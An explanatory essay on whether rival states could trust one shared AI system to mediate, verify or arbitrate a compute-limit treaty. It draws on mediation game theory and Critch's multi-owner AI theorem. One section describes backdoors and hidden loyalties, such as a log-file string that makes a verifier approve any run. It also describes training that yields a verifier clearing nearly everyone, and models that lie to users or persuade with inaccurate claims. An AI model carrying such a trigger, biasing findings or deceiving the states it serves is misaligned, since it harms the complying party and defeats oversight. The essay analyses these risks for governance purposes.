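# Whether rival states could ever trust the same AI system

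## What a shared AI would do, and what trusting it would mean

A shared AI is a single artificial intelligence system that two rival states both use for a task between them, such as mediating a dispute or checking that each keeps to a treaty. The most likely maker is a firm in one of the two countries, since most leading AI development takes place in the United States and China. The builder state is the country whose firms or agencies made the system. Both states have to decide whether to rely on the system, the rival because the other side made it, and the builder state because the rival may have studied it for weaknesses.

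*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft agreement in which the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the computation used to train new AI models. Computation is measured in FLOP, single arithmetic steps on a chip. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller runs. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the ban would cover training runs as large as those behind some existing models. The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

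Suppose the two governments take up the draft anyway and bring in one AI model. Each side tells the model its concerns, and the model proposes a figure for the limit. Once the treaty is in force, the model reads records from the monitored data centres and reports what the chips were doing. An American firm then declares a run of 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but Chinese intelligence believes the run was larger. Both governments ask the model, which another American firm built, how large the run was.

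If the true figure is 1.1 × 10^24, the firm has broken the treaty. An estimate ten per cent too low would put the run at 0.99 × 10^24, just inside the limit. A handful of cases would not expose an error of that size, and China would have no obvious way to tell whether it was an accident.

### The roles, in rising order of authority

At a minimum, a shared AI could advise each government separately, answering questions such as what a lower limit would cost its industry or which clauses the other side might accept. A deceived state would get bad advice, but it could limit the damage by asking its own experts before acting. Its questions could also reveal its concerns. If a government asks how much a lower limit would hurt its military laboratories, anyone who can read the system's records can see that it is worried about them.

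A mediator helps two sides reach agreement but cannot bind them. In this role, the model would take in the terms each side would privately accept, look for a figure that satisfies both and draft the text. Suppose China wants a high limit but would settle for 5 × 10^23, and the United States wants a low one but would go up to 2 × 10^24. Any figure in between is a possible deal. A mediator that favoured the United States could propose 5 × 10^23, and China might well sign without learning that the United States would have accepted a limit four times as high. The right to refuse lets a state avoid a deal worse than no deal, but a biased mediator could still steer it into a worse deal than it could have had.

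A treaty verifier would work after the treaty is signed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes verification as processes or tools that raise one party's confidence in the other's compliance, typically by catching violations. Its demanding target is to make cheating many times more expensive, so that a forbidden training run might take over a hundred times as long. A corrupted verifier would remove that obstacle for one side only. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. By that estimate, a verifier that overlooked Chinese training runs for half a year could erase the American lead while American firms were paused. The draft agreement also provides for sanctions and, if needed, for disrupting a forbidden project, so a false alarm could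 bring both on a state that had complied.

An arbiter has the most authority, because both sides have agreed in advance to accept its decision. In the dispute over the American run, a verifier would report a number and leave the governments to argue about it. An arbiter would rule that the firm must delete the model or may keep it. A deceived state would have to obey a rigged ruling or break its promise in public. It could lose even that choice if machinery carried out the ruling. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices inside AI chips that could both check and enforce the rules between states.

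Politics may limit this role. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that President Trump and President Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). An arbiter whose rulings automatically triggered military action would be hard to reconcile with that agreement, though one that ruled on inspections or fines would not raise the same difficulty.

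### What a state would have to believe

Trusting a shared AI in any of these roles means acting on its output without redoing the work. A government could reasonably do this only if it held five beliefs about the system, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

The system has to be competent. In the training case, it must estimate computation from incomplete records and distinguish training from inference (running a finished model), even when someone has disguised one as the other. The two governments could test this together on runs whose size they already know.

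A shared AI also has to be impartial, which means weighing the same evidence the same way whichever country it concerns. Competence does not ensure this, because a system that is very good at reading chip records is also good at finding innocent explanations for one side's irregularities. Impartiality is difficult because a shared AI would have two principals, the parties whose instructions and interests it is meant to serve, and in a dispute they would want opposite findings.

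Even if joint tests satisfy both governments on these points, the tests cover only one copy on one day. Each government must also believe that the system now in use is the one they agreed on, with the same internal settings and instructions.

Secrecy is another obstacle to verification. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so closely linked that any inspections would have to expose states' military and economic secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* adds that such openness could speed up the transfer of technology between rivals. Ideally, according to the paper, a trusted third party would inspect everything and share only broad findings, but a third party that all major powers would trust is extremely hard to find. A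 shared AI might fill that role. It could read a data centre's full records and release a single line, provided that neither government could access what it had read.

Finally, each state must believe that the other cannot alter the system or cut it off. The Straits Times reported that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. If a treaty system ran on an American company's machines, a similar decision could cut China off from it, possibly when China most needed it.

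All of this assumes that evidence can produce trust, which is disputed. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that Western security practice tends to treat trust as something that rules, mechanisms and transparency can build gradually, while Chinese practice more commonly treats it as a precondition for cooperation. A government that took the Chinese view might refuse joint inspections before learning what they would reveal. Xiao considers "strategic mutual trust" on AI unrealistic for now and recommends narrow technical cooperation to make miscalculation less likely. The five beliefs suit that modest aim because they concern a machine and the arrangements around it, and don't require either government to think well of the other.

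### How a language model is made, and where its maker can shape it

The most likely basis for a shared AI is a language model, a program that responds to text with text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Scher and colleagues put the count at hundreds of billions to trillions. The weights usually start as random values, so the model produces gibberish at first.

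Developers first collect training data, such as web pages, books and computer code, and cut it into short pieces called tokens. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes an error, normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives an error of about 4.6. The program adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, then repeats the process on more text. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and habits of argument from the data.

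Engineers don't write the code that determines how a model describes a border dispute, and as Scher and colleagues point out, nobody can set the weights by hand to give a model a particular goal. So an inspector from a suspicious state who obtained the weights would have a huge table of numbers, with no sentence saying which state the model favors.

This first stage produces a base model, which continues text but is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, selected body of material. People grade the model's answers, or other models grade them against written rules, and training adjusts the weights to make highly graded answers more likely. Fine-tuning largely determines whether the finished model refuses to answer a contested question, takes a side or sets out both accounts.

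A builder state, or a firm under its influence, can influence the model at every stage of this process. Its engineers choose the training data, including how much comes from each country's newspapers and officials. They write the grading rules and hire the graders. They can add examples that plant a specific behaviour. After training, they write the instructions that the model receives before every conversation and issue the updates.

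Under one proposal published in Lawfare, a joint US-China laboratory would build a single base model and fine-tune two versions of it, one for each country's political context and values. That might suit two domestic markets, but it would not give the two governments a shared AI, because each would be consulting a different system. The plan also indicates that inspecting the base model would settle little, since its owners expect to make two politically distinct products from it.

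Developers often publish the rules they want a model to follow in a document called a model spec, and a state could use one to promise that its AI will respect other countries' sovereignty. Such a promise has a related limit, because China could read an entire American model spec and still not know how closely the model's weights follow it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers these promises and lists, as future work, better methods for making models comply with their specs, especially under pressure in high-stakes settings.

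### How it could fail

Unintended national bias is the least sinister possibility. National bias is a model's measurable tendency to favour one country's interests or account of events, intended or not, and researchers have looked for it in models now in use. In the training case, even if every engineer acted in good faith, the model might have learned from far more American engineering documents than Chinese ones. It might then recognise an odd pattern in an American data centre as routine maintenance but flag the same pattern in a Chinese one.

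A hidden loyalty is a disposition that someone deliberately planted in a model to make it favour one party while appearing neutral. It may be a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that only a particular input triggers. For example, a certain string of characters in a log file could cause the model to approve whatever run the log describes. Joint tests would miss this unless a tester happened to include the string.

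A model might also have aims that nobody chose. Training rewards results, and the disposition that earns the reward may differ from the one the developers had in mind. If they reward the verifier for findings that both governments accept, training could produce a verifier that clears nearly everybody, because a finding of "no breach" draws the fewest complaints. That would harm whichever state is obeying the treaty. Scher and colleagues cite documented cases of current models exploiting unintended solutions and lying to users despite their developers' efforts. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, go further and write that the field has "little to no understanding" of how such systems function and no robust means to steer them. That is a strong form of the claim, and both works come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international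 halt to frontier AI. The documented cases do not depend on the stronger claim. A failure of this kind would deceive the state that built the model as well as its rival, so the two governments share at least one danger.

After both sides have approved the system, someone with access to the machines could still tamper with it by swapping in different weights, fine-tuning the model again or rewriting its standing instructions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concludes that the devices it proposes would need enclosures able to withstand highly motivated nation states, and a shared AI would face the same kind of attacker. Even if the machines are secure, a state can still falsify the records it submits or word them to push the model towards a wrong answer. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that current machine learning systems are vulnerable to such adversarial attacks, and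 that this weakness could persist even as systems become much more capable.

From outside, these failures are hard to tell apart. A ruling that wrongly clears an American data centre looks the same whether the cause was lopsided training data, a planted trigger, a badly chosen reward or tampering by a technician with a password. But the right response depends on the cause. Lopsided data calls for more training, while a planted trigger would probably end the treaty. The United States would have a strong incentive to call the error an accident, and China would have little reason to accept that without evidence of its own.

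### Whether any rival states share an AI today

A brief search of news from September to late November 2026 found no rival states sharing an AI system. This is weak evidence that none do, especially since governments might keep such an arrangement secret.

The nearest case to a shared AI was a negotiator describing how AI could help his own side. Kirill Dmitriev, an envoy of President Putin, told a conference of the Russian bank Sber that AI is useful for asking how an agreement could better reflect Russia's position. *Putin's representative said he is discussing the details of a peace agreement* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, presented this as work on a Ukraine settlement. Gândul's *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială*, a Romanian report that draws on the Russian agency TASS, is more careful, saying that Dmitriev spoke about diplomacy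 in general and did not specify whether he had used AI in the peace negotiations. If Ukraine had been using the same system, Russia would have needed it to keep a question like his confidential.

The United States and China are holding talks in 2026 on creating a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents and on sharing how they test models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two countries also have an understanding on human control of military AI, but it has no verifier. It doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported, and neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

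## How much trust the task needs, compared with human mediators

No government can be certain that an intermediary is honest, whether it is a diplomat or a computer program, but it only needs enough confidence for the task. Let p be the probability that the intermediary is honest, G the gain from using an honest one, and L the loss from using a rigged one, both compared with using no intermediary. On average, using the intermediary is worth pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive when p is greater than L/(G + L).

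Suppose both states must obey an arbiter's ruling. If a state would gain 10 from an honest ruling and lose 90 from a rigged one, it should agree to arbitration only if p, the probability of an honest ruling, is above 0.9. A state can refuse a mediator's proposals, so it has less to lose, though a rigged mediator could still deprive it of a better deal or leak its secrets. If the state would gain 10 from an honest mediator and lose 10 from a rigged one, p only has to be above 0.5.

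A threshold of 0.9 is hard to reach if "honest" covers all five beliefs about a shared AI, from its competence to its safety from tampering. A state that was 97 per cent sure of each, and whose doubts were independent, would be only about 86 per cent sure that all five held. Governments can lower the threshold by changing the task. If a right of appeal cut the loss from a rigged ruling from 90 to 30, the threshold would fall to 0.75.

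The level of trust an AI needs also depends on whether a good human arbiter is available. A human arbiter with a p of 0.95 is worth 5 on the first set of figures (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90). An AI with the same possible gain and loss would need a p above 0.95 to be the better choice. But if the AI could read every record from every data centre, and this doubled the gain to 20, it would be the better choice at any p above about 0.86.

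### Why a mediator that only wants peace may not be believed

An intermediary's honesty depends partly on what it wants. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, modelled a mediator who advises one state on whether its opponent is willing to fight. The figures below follow from his illustrative values.

Two states are bargaining over something they can divide, such as territory. State A holds 60 per cent of it and would win a war with probability 0.4. State B might fight for a larger share, depending on how costly war would be for it. Only B knows these costs. There is an even chance that B would rather fight than accept the present division. The mediator has a hint about B's costs that is right 60 per cent of the time. The mediator speaks to A, then A makes B an offer, and B either accepts it or goes to war.

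Suppose the mediator gets a hint that B probably won't fight. If it passes this on and A believes it, A's best offer is an even split, and the risk of war is 20 per cent. If the mediator lies and warns that B is ready to fight, and A believes that, A offers B about 58 per cent and the risk falls to about 3 per cent. A mediator that cares only about peace will therefore give the warning whatever it has learned. A can work this out beforehand, so it ignores the warning even when it is true.

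A will believe a mediator whose preferences are close to its own. A mediator that also wants A to keep territory has a reason to be honest, because needless concessions hurt it too. With these numbers, it has to care about A's share at least 0.78 times as much as A does, but no more than about 1.38 times as much. If it cared more, it would hide a real danger to stop A from conceding anything.

Kydd illustrates this with two cases. In 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent word to General Galtieri that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. This was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and Galtieri didn't believe the message. In 1999, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while Russia was warning Slobodan Milosevic to take a NATO ground attack seriously, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that he did so because Russia was known to favour Serbia.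 Kydd also cites a dissenting account, in which Russia was no longer on Milosevic's side and the threat of invasion mattered little.

Suppose developers train a shared AI by rewarding it whenever two negotiators sign an agreement. The training would favour telling both Washington and Beijing that the other side is about to walk out. If both governments knew about this training, they would discount the model's warnings. If the model instead had an American bias, Washington might believe it when it recommended a concession, but Beijing would have no reason to.

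In Kydd's account of "cheap talk", meaning messages that the sender loses nothing by sending, a speaker who is wholly indifferent to what the listener does can be honest, like a stranger asked for the time. Few human mediators could meet this condition, because diplomats are rarely indifferent to war. Developers could try to train a model to meet it by rewarding only accuracy, not agreement between the states, though both states would then need evidence that the training had worked.

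The answer changes when the mediator's job is to vouch for one side's good faith. Kydd (2005), in *The Honest Broker*, considers two parties, A and B, who would each like to cooperate but fear that the other will cheat. If the mediator works with them only once, both can believe it only if it would rather see no deal than see either of them cheated. B could not believe a mediator that favours A, because it would call A trustworthy regardless of the facts. A mediator that cared only about cooperation would not be believed either, since it would vouch for everybody.

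Rauchhaus found that neutral mediators can be credible about a side's willingness to fight, which seems to contradict Kydd's first paper. Kydd attributes the difference to definitions. Rauchhaus's neutral mediator prefers an outcome between the two possible settlements, while Kydd's unbiased one doesn't care where the settlement falls. They agree that a mediator concerned only with avoiding war is ineffective, so rewarding an AI only for getting the sides to agree looks like a mistake under either definition.

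### What a mediator has to know

Both of Kydd's models assume that the mediator already knows something the parties don't. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, consider a mediator that has to learn everything from the parties. Suppose a war would do a state great harm, and its rival doesn't know this. If the state tells a mediator that passes it on, the rival will offer less, so the state has the same reason to bluff as in direct talks. If the mediator keeps it secret, the rival's offer doesn't change. In their worked example, the risk of war is 50 per cent with or without a mediator, and they prove that mediation also leaves the risk unchanged in a broad class of crises in which either side can reject a settlement.

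An AI that knew only what the two governments typed into it might save time or draft better clauses, but it couldn't make either side's claims about its own resolve more believable. A shared AI with access to data-centre records would have information of its own. Fey and Ramsay's example of a mediator with independent information is Robert Gates, who in 1990 used American intelligence and war games to show India and Pakistan what they would lose in a war.

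Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, are more hopeful about a mediator with no information of its own. In their model, the states are unsure of each other's strength rather than each other's costs, and each privately tells the mediator whether it is strong or weak. If both say they are weak, the mediator proposes an equal split. If only one says it is strong, the mediator sometimes proposes a larger share for that state and sometimes an equal split. If both say they are strong, the mediator usually proposes an equal split but sometimes quits, even though war is likely to follow, to discourage weak states from claiming to be strong. A strong state offered half can't tell whether its rival is weak, so it accepts.

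This mediator prevents as many wars as an arbiter who could enforce a decision, provided that it keeps secrets and quits when it should. Kydd objected in 2003 that such a mediator is "really an automaton", because a real diplomat who wanted peace wouldn't walk away from a possible deal. A computer program might walk away, and if both states could confirm that nobody had altered it, they could rely on it to quit whenever its rules required.

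*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested whether pairs of people negotiating over a shared resource did better directly or through a computer that followed a publicly announced, theoretically optimal rule. People were more willing to admit weakness to the computer than to each other, but they reached peaceful settlements no more often. One reason is that if even a few weak players lie, a strong player offered half has reason to reject the offer. The subjects were not diplomats, but the result suggests that an honest machine with a public rule would not be enough by itself. A language model would have a further disadvantage, because its weights, even if published, would not give negotiators a rule they could read.

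The historical evidence is mixed on how a mediator's bias affects disputes, and clearer on the role of information. Kydd cites Regan, who linked neutral interventions to longer conflicts than biased ones, and Gelpi, who found that a challenger does worse in a crisis when the mediator is its ally. Many of Gelpi's mediators were great powers that could also threaten or pay their allies, so his finding doesn't show that the allies believed them. Fey and Ramsay report Savun's finding that mediators succeed to the extent that they have good outside information. In their own reanalysis of a large set of interstate disputes, they found that mediators who only passed on information, and had no source of their own, made no significant difference to whether a dispute ended.

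### Two human intermediaries

Governments have often limited a mediator's task to what they trusted it to do. Iran refused to negotiate directly with the United States over the American hostages in Tehran, so Algerian diplomats carried proposals between them in 1980 and 1981. Algeria already represented Iran's interests in Washington, which gave Iran some reason to trust it. In January 1981 the Algerian government issued the final terms as declarations, which each state accepted separately.

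The exchange itself needed little faith in Algeria's judgement. The United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. The money was to be released once Algeria certified that the 52 hostages had left Iran, which the United States could check for itself within hours. For disputed financial claims, which called for judgement, the two states set up a tribunal with members appointed by each side and others from third countries.

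In 1971 Argentina and Chile agreed to submit their dispute over islands in the Beagle Channel, at the southern tip of South America, to binding arbitration under the British Crown. Argentina also had a dispute with Britain over the Falklands, so the agreement gave the decision to five judges from the International Court of Justice. Britain could approve or reject their decision but not change it. The 1977 award gave the islands to Chile. Argentina declared it void in January 1978, and by December the countries were close to war.

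Pope John Paul II then sent Cardinal Antonio Samorè, and in January 1979 both governments asked the Vatican to mediate and promised not to use force. Chile accepted the Pope's proposal of December 1980, but Argentina did not. Since the proposal wasn't binding, the talks could continue, and the two countries signed a treaty in 1984 that left the islands with Chile but limited its maritime claims. Argentina had rejected a binding decision from judges, then stayed for almost six years in a mediation it was free to leave, which fits the view that states need less trust to accept a mediator than a judge.

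The Vatican is an awkward case for Kydd's first model, since it plainly wanted peace and had no stake in the islands. But besides reporting on each side's willingness to fight, it proposed terms and kept the talks going through a change of government in Argentina. Kydd says his model covers only one of the things mediators do.

### How an AI would differ from a diplomat

Kydd's theory depends on the parties knowing what the mediator wants. Governments can study an envoy's nationality, career and past positions, so Galtieri could guess which side Haig was on. Governments could read an AI's stated training goals, but training might have produced other aims, or someone might have planted a hidden loyalty.

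Concern for their reputation helps keep human mediators honest even when their interests aren't ideal. In Kydd's 2005 model, nobody hires a mediator again after it has vouched for a party that then cheats, and the prospect of losing future work can outweigh a moderate bias. According to *Artificial Influence* (2023), AI systems don't have reputational concerns in the way that humans do. The firm that built the system has a reputation to protect, but its government might force it to cheat once, in a dispute important enough to be worth the lost business. A good record would also belong to a particular set of weights, so it could be a poor guide to how the system behaves after an update.

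People would also have to face punishment for deception. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that democratic governments face worse consequences at home for deceiving the parties, because a free press is more likely to expose them. By that logic, an American firm might be easier to trust than a firm in a country without a free press, provided journalists could discover the deception. A bias hidden in billions of weights could be much harder for a reporter to find than a lie told at a meeting.

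Diplomats are fairly easy to replace. When Samorè died in 1983, the Vatican continued the mediation without him. States that lost faith in an AI could also switch to another, but most of the leading alternatives come from the same two countries. An AI would be easier to keep than a diplomat, because the states could store an approved copy and run it unchanged for decades if they had suitable machines.

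An AI's clearest advantage over human mediators is that it can be tested more thoroughly. Fresh copies of a model can judge the same case 3,000 times with the countries' names swapped, each with no memory of the earlier answers. No diplomat would do this, and one who did would remember the earlier answers. If a model made no errors on 3,000 randomly chosen cases, its error rate on cases of that kind would probably be below 0.1 per cent.

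Even so, this might not satisfy a state considering an arbiter. Suppose the state initially sees an 80 per cent chance that the system is honest, a 10 per cent chance that it has an ordinary bias and a 10 per cent chance that it has a backdoor that ordinary tests can't trigger. Perfect test results would rule out the ordinary bias and raise p to about 0.89, just short of the 0.9 needed in the first example. More tests of the same kind would not raise it further.

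An AI might also be better than a diplomat at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human. Elite debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and could win bonuses of up to £1,000, moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In a separate test with real money, an AI raised donations by more than three times as much as canvassers did.

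The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

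This matters for a mediator because the low threshold of 0.5 depended on the state being free to refuse a deal. If the system can talk negotiators into a bad deal, that freedom protects the state less. If the expected loss rose from 10 to 30, the threshold would rise to 0.75. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test professional negotiators, who they say might be better persuaders than the experts they recruited. They also did not test whether negotiators are harder to persuade. A delegation with specialists and instructions from its capital would probably resist more than a survey participant chatting alone.

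The same experiments suggest some precautions. Governments could limit the length and speed of the mediator's messages, and have staff who haven't spoken to it check its factual claims. They could also wait before signing, since in the experiments the AI's effect on participants shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Negotiators in a crisis may not have months, but a government could require that the people who approve a deal never talk to the system that proposed it.

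## What the system should aim at when two adversaries own it

A shared AI that only checks facts can aim at accuracy. If it also has to propose a limit on training runs or choose an inspection schedule, it needs a rule for trading one state's interests against the other's.

The simplest rule is a weighted sum, which the economist John Harsanyi recommended for groups in general. Each state gives every outcome a score, called its utility. The system multiplies each state's score by a weight, adds the results and picks the outcome with the highest total. With equal weights, an outcome that scores 10 for the United States and 4 for China beats one that scores 6 for each. If the weights were 0.3 for the United States and 0.7 for China, the second outcome would win, by 6 to 5.8. The two governments would then only have to bargain over the weights.

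*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) showed that this rule fails when the owners disagree about how the world works as well as what they want. Critch had in mind cases such as two nations, allies or adversaries, deciding whether to deploy one very powerful AI together. If they can't agree on what it should do, they may build separate systems and race each other.

### Where a fixed weighted sum fails

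In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. The robot's camera will show the cake as red or green. Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will look red, Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green, and each knows what the other thinks.

Splitting the cake evenly gives Alice and Bob 20 each. Suppose they instead tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Alice is 90% sure it will look red and values a whole cake at 30, so she expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Bob values it the same but is 90% sure it will look green, so he also expects 27, and they both prefer this bet to sharing.

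A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the bet, because the colour doesn't affect how much anybody enjoys the cake and so doesn't affect the robot's choice. The robot gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below 1/3, splits it if her weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives it all to her if her weight is above 2/3. Critch shows that even at exactly 1/3 or 2/3, at least one of them does worse than under the bet.

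Rival states could make similar bets. If Washington expects the first inspections to find violations and Beijing expects them to find none, both might like a treaty that gets stricter after a violation and loosens after a year without one.

### Critch's theorem

Critch looked for policies that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one side without being worse for the other. A policy here is a complete plan of what the system would do after every possible series of observations. He proved that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when, for some pair of starting weights, the system always chooses the action that maximises

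w(A) × P(A) × V(A) + w(B) × P(B) × V(B)

Here w(A) is state A's starting weight. P(A) is the probability that A's beliefs assigned to everything the system has observed so far, given the actions it took. V(A) is the benefit A would expect from the action under its own beliefs. The terms for state B are defined the same way. If the two states share the same beliefs, P(A) and P(B) are always equal and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

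The system has to judge each state's interests by that state's own beliefs. If A thinks a lower limit would prevent a disaster and B thinks it would achieve nothing, the system uses A's estimate of the benefit to A. The formula doesn't include the system's own estimate.

The system also has to shift priority towards whichever state predicts its observations better. Suppose it receives a monthly report on the data centres that is either clean or suspect. State A gives each clean report a probability of 0.8, state B gives it 0.4, and their weights start equal at 0.5. After one clean report, A's weight is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and B's is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so their shares of the total are 2/3 and 1/3. After three clean reports the shares are 8/9 and 1/9, and after ten B's share is about 0.1 per cent.

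Suppose the system must choose between an action worth 10 to A and nothing to B, and another worth 30 to B and nothing to A. At the start, each state has a weight of 0.5, and B's option wins 15 to 5. After two clean reports, the weights are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and A's option wins 8 to 6, even though B cares about the decision as much as before.

### How the losing side would see the drift

B had good reason to accept this arrangement at the start. B gave a suspect report a probability of 0.6 and A gave it 0.2, so such a report would have raised B's weight from 0.5 to 0.75. By its own estimates, B expected its weight to be about 0.58 after the first report. A expected its own weight to rise by the same amount.

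After three clean reports, B might suspect fraud, because it had given such a run only a 6.4 per cent chance. If B had also seen a 5 per cent chance that A had rigged the reports to come out clean, the three reports would raise its estimate of that chance to about 45 per cent. If B had declared this suspicion at the start, the weights would still have moved towards A, but less far, to 0.82 and 0.18.

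The rule would also give A a motive for fraud. A state that can influence what the system observes can increase its own weight by making its predictions come true. Critch's model leaves this out because only the machine makes decisions once the owners have chosen its policy.

B might withdraw. *Demonstrating Restraint*, which considers whether the United States could credibly promise not to exploit a large lead in AI, gives two reasons such promises fail: the balance of power can change, and so can the people in government and what they want. Both apply here. A new government in B might find that the system gives B a weight of one ninth and still pursues the previous government's aims.

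Critch also assumes that both owners know the policy and each other's beliefs, and that neither wants to change its mind after learning what the other thinks. He calls this assumption critical, but it fits states with intelligence services poorly. If B is pessimistic because of secret reports about the data centres, A should revise its own estimate in response. Critch accepts that the assumption is unrealistic when one side has seen things the other hasn't, and suggests that the owners might trade information for weight. A government might hesitate to share information that could expose a spy.

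The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights either. A policy that serves only A is Pareto optimal, because any change that helped B would leave A worse off. B would compare any offer with what it could get by building its own system, and would have a reason to exaggerate how well it could do alone.

Critch, Nishant Desai and Stuart Russell generalized the theorem into a framework in 2018 and tried it on a simple simulated agent. Owners can also differ in how much they care about the future. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) concludes that a consistent compromise between such owners needs a reward that depends on past events as well as the present situation.

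Two states could still choose fixed weights and give up the gains from betting. In the cake example, each side would then expect 20 instead of 27. Adversaries might reasonably accept that loss in exchange for a system whose priorities don't change.

### Why each state would misreport what it wants

Even with fixed weights, the system needs to know each state's true scores. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies how this affects the owners' behaviour. In an assistance game, a machine serves a person whose aims it doesn't know at first and learns them from what the person does. A single person wants the machine to learn their true aims, but when it serves several people, it aims at the best total while each person wants the best result for themselves, so each may gain by misleading it.

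Suppose a shared AI has to choose between monthly, quarterly and yearly inspections, and each state divides 100 points among them:

| | Monthly | Quarterly | Yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A's true scores | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| State B's true scores | 0 | 45 | 55 |
| Total | 60 | 85 | 55 |

If both states are honest, quarterly inspections win. But if only A exaggerates, by putting all 100 of its points on monthly inspections, monthly inspections win, and A gets an outcome it values at 60 instead of 40. B has the same incentive to put all its points on yearly inspections. If both exaggerate, monthly and yearly inspections tie at 100 points each and quarterly inspections get none. A coin toss between monthly and yearly is worth only 30 to A and 27.5 to B. Even so, each state does better by exaggerating, whether or not the other does.

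Fickinger and colleagues derived a general limit from a 1973 theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Suppose the owners care little about what happens while the machine is learning, compared with what it does afterwards. If the machine doesn't choose at random, some owner's best strategy will then depend on what the others do, unless the machine picks between just two outcomes or lets one owner dictate. A ruling of "breach" or "no breach" has just two outcomes, so a state could do no better than ask for the one it prefers. But two opposed states would always ask for opposite rulings, so evidence or a default would have to decide.

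Gibbard's theorem assumes that owners might rank the outcomes in any order. For a limit on training runs, each state probably has a favourite figure and likes other figures less the further they are from it. The system could then choose the median of the two reported favourites and a default agreed in advance, and neither state could gain by lying. But lying doesn't help because the reports make little difference to the result. If one state wants 10^23 FLOP, the other wants 10^25 and the default is 10^24, the system chooses the default.

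In a simulation by Fickinger and colleagues, two people each showed a robot a route across a small grid, and the robot inferred from both routes what it should look for. The second person did best by showing the route they actually preferred when the two people's aims overlapped, but did better with a misleading route when the first person wanted something the second didn't value at all. One small grid is weak evidence, but the result fits the intuition that rivals have more reason to lie than partners do.

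One remedy is to make lying hurt the liar's own interests. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, December 2020), a second paper with the same main title, describes a method that makes honesty each person's best strategy without letting one person dictate the result or limiting the choice to two outcomes. It works if people earn enough of the total benefit through their own work before the machine takes over, because a misleading demonstration then loses them some of that benefit. Similarly, a state that claims to want monthly inspections could have to open its own data centres every month for a year before the system counts the claim. This would work less well for a single momentous decision, because a year of extra inspections would be a small sacrifice compared with what was at stake.

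The two governments should probably also agree on one set of rules. *Interacting Principal-Agent Games* (2026) considers principals who each design their own rules for getting honest reports and deciding what to do with them. In one example, if the second principal ignores the reports it receives, the first does best by using the ones it receives. The second then does best by using its reports too. Once it does, the first does best by ignoring its reports, and then so does the second, which returns them to where they started. Two governments that wrote separate instructions for a shared AI might keep revising them in a similar way.

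### A treaty as the target

A treaty is one set of rules that both states have already agreed on. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose AI agents that follow their state's instructions unless that would breach a designated treaty. *Law-Following AI 3* had earlier argued that AI systems without such limits make it harder for leading nations to make credible promises about how they will use very advanced AI.

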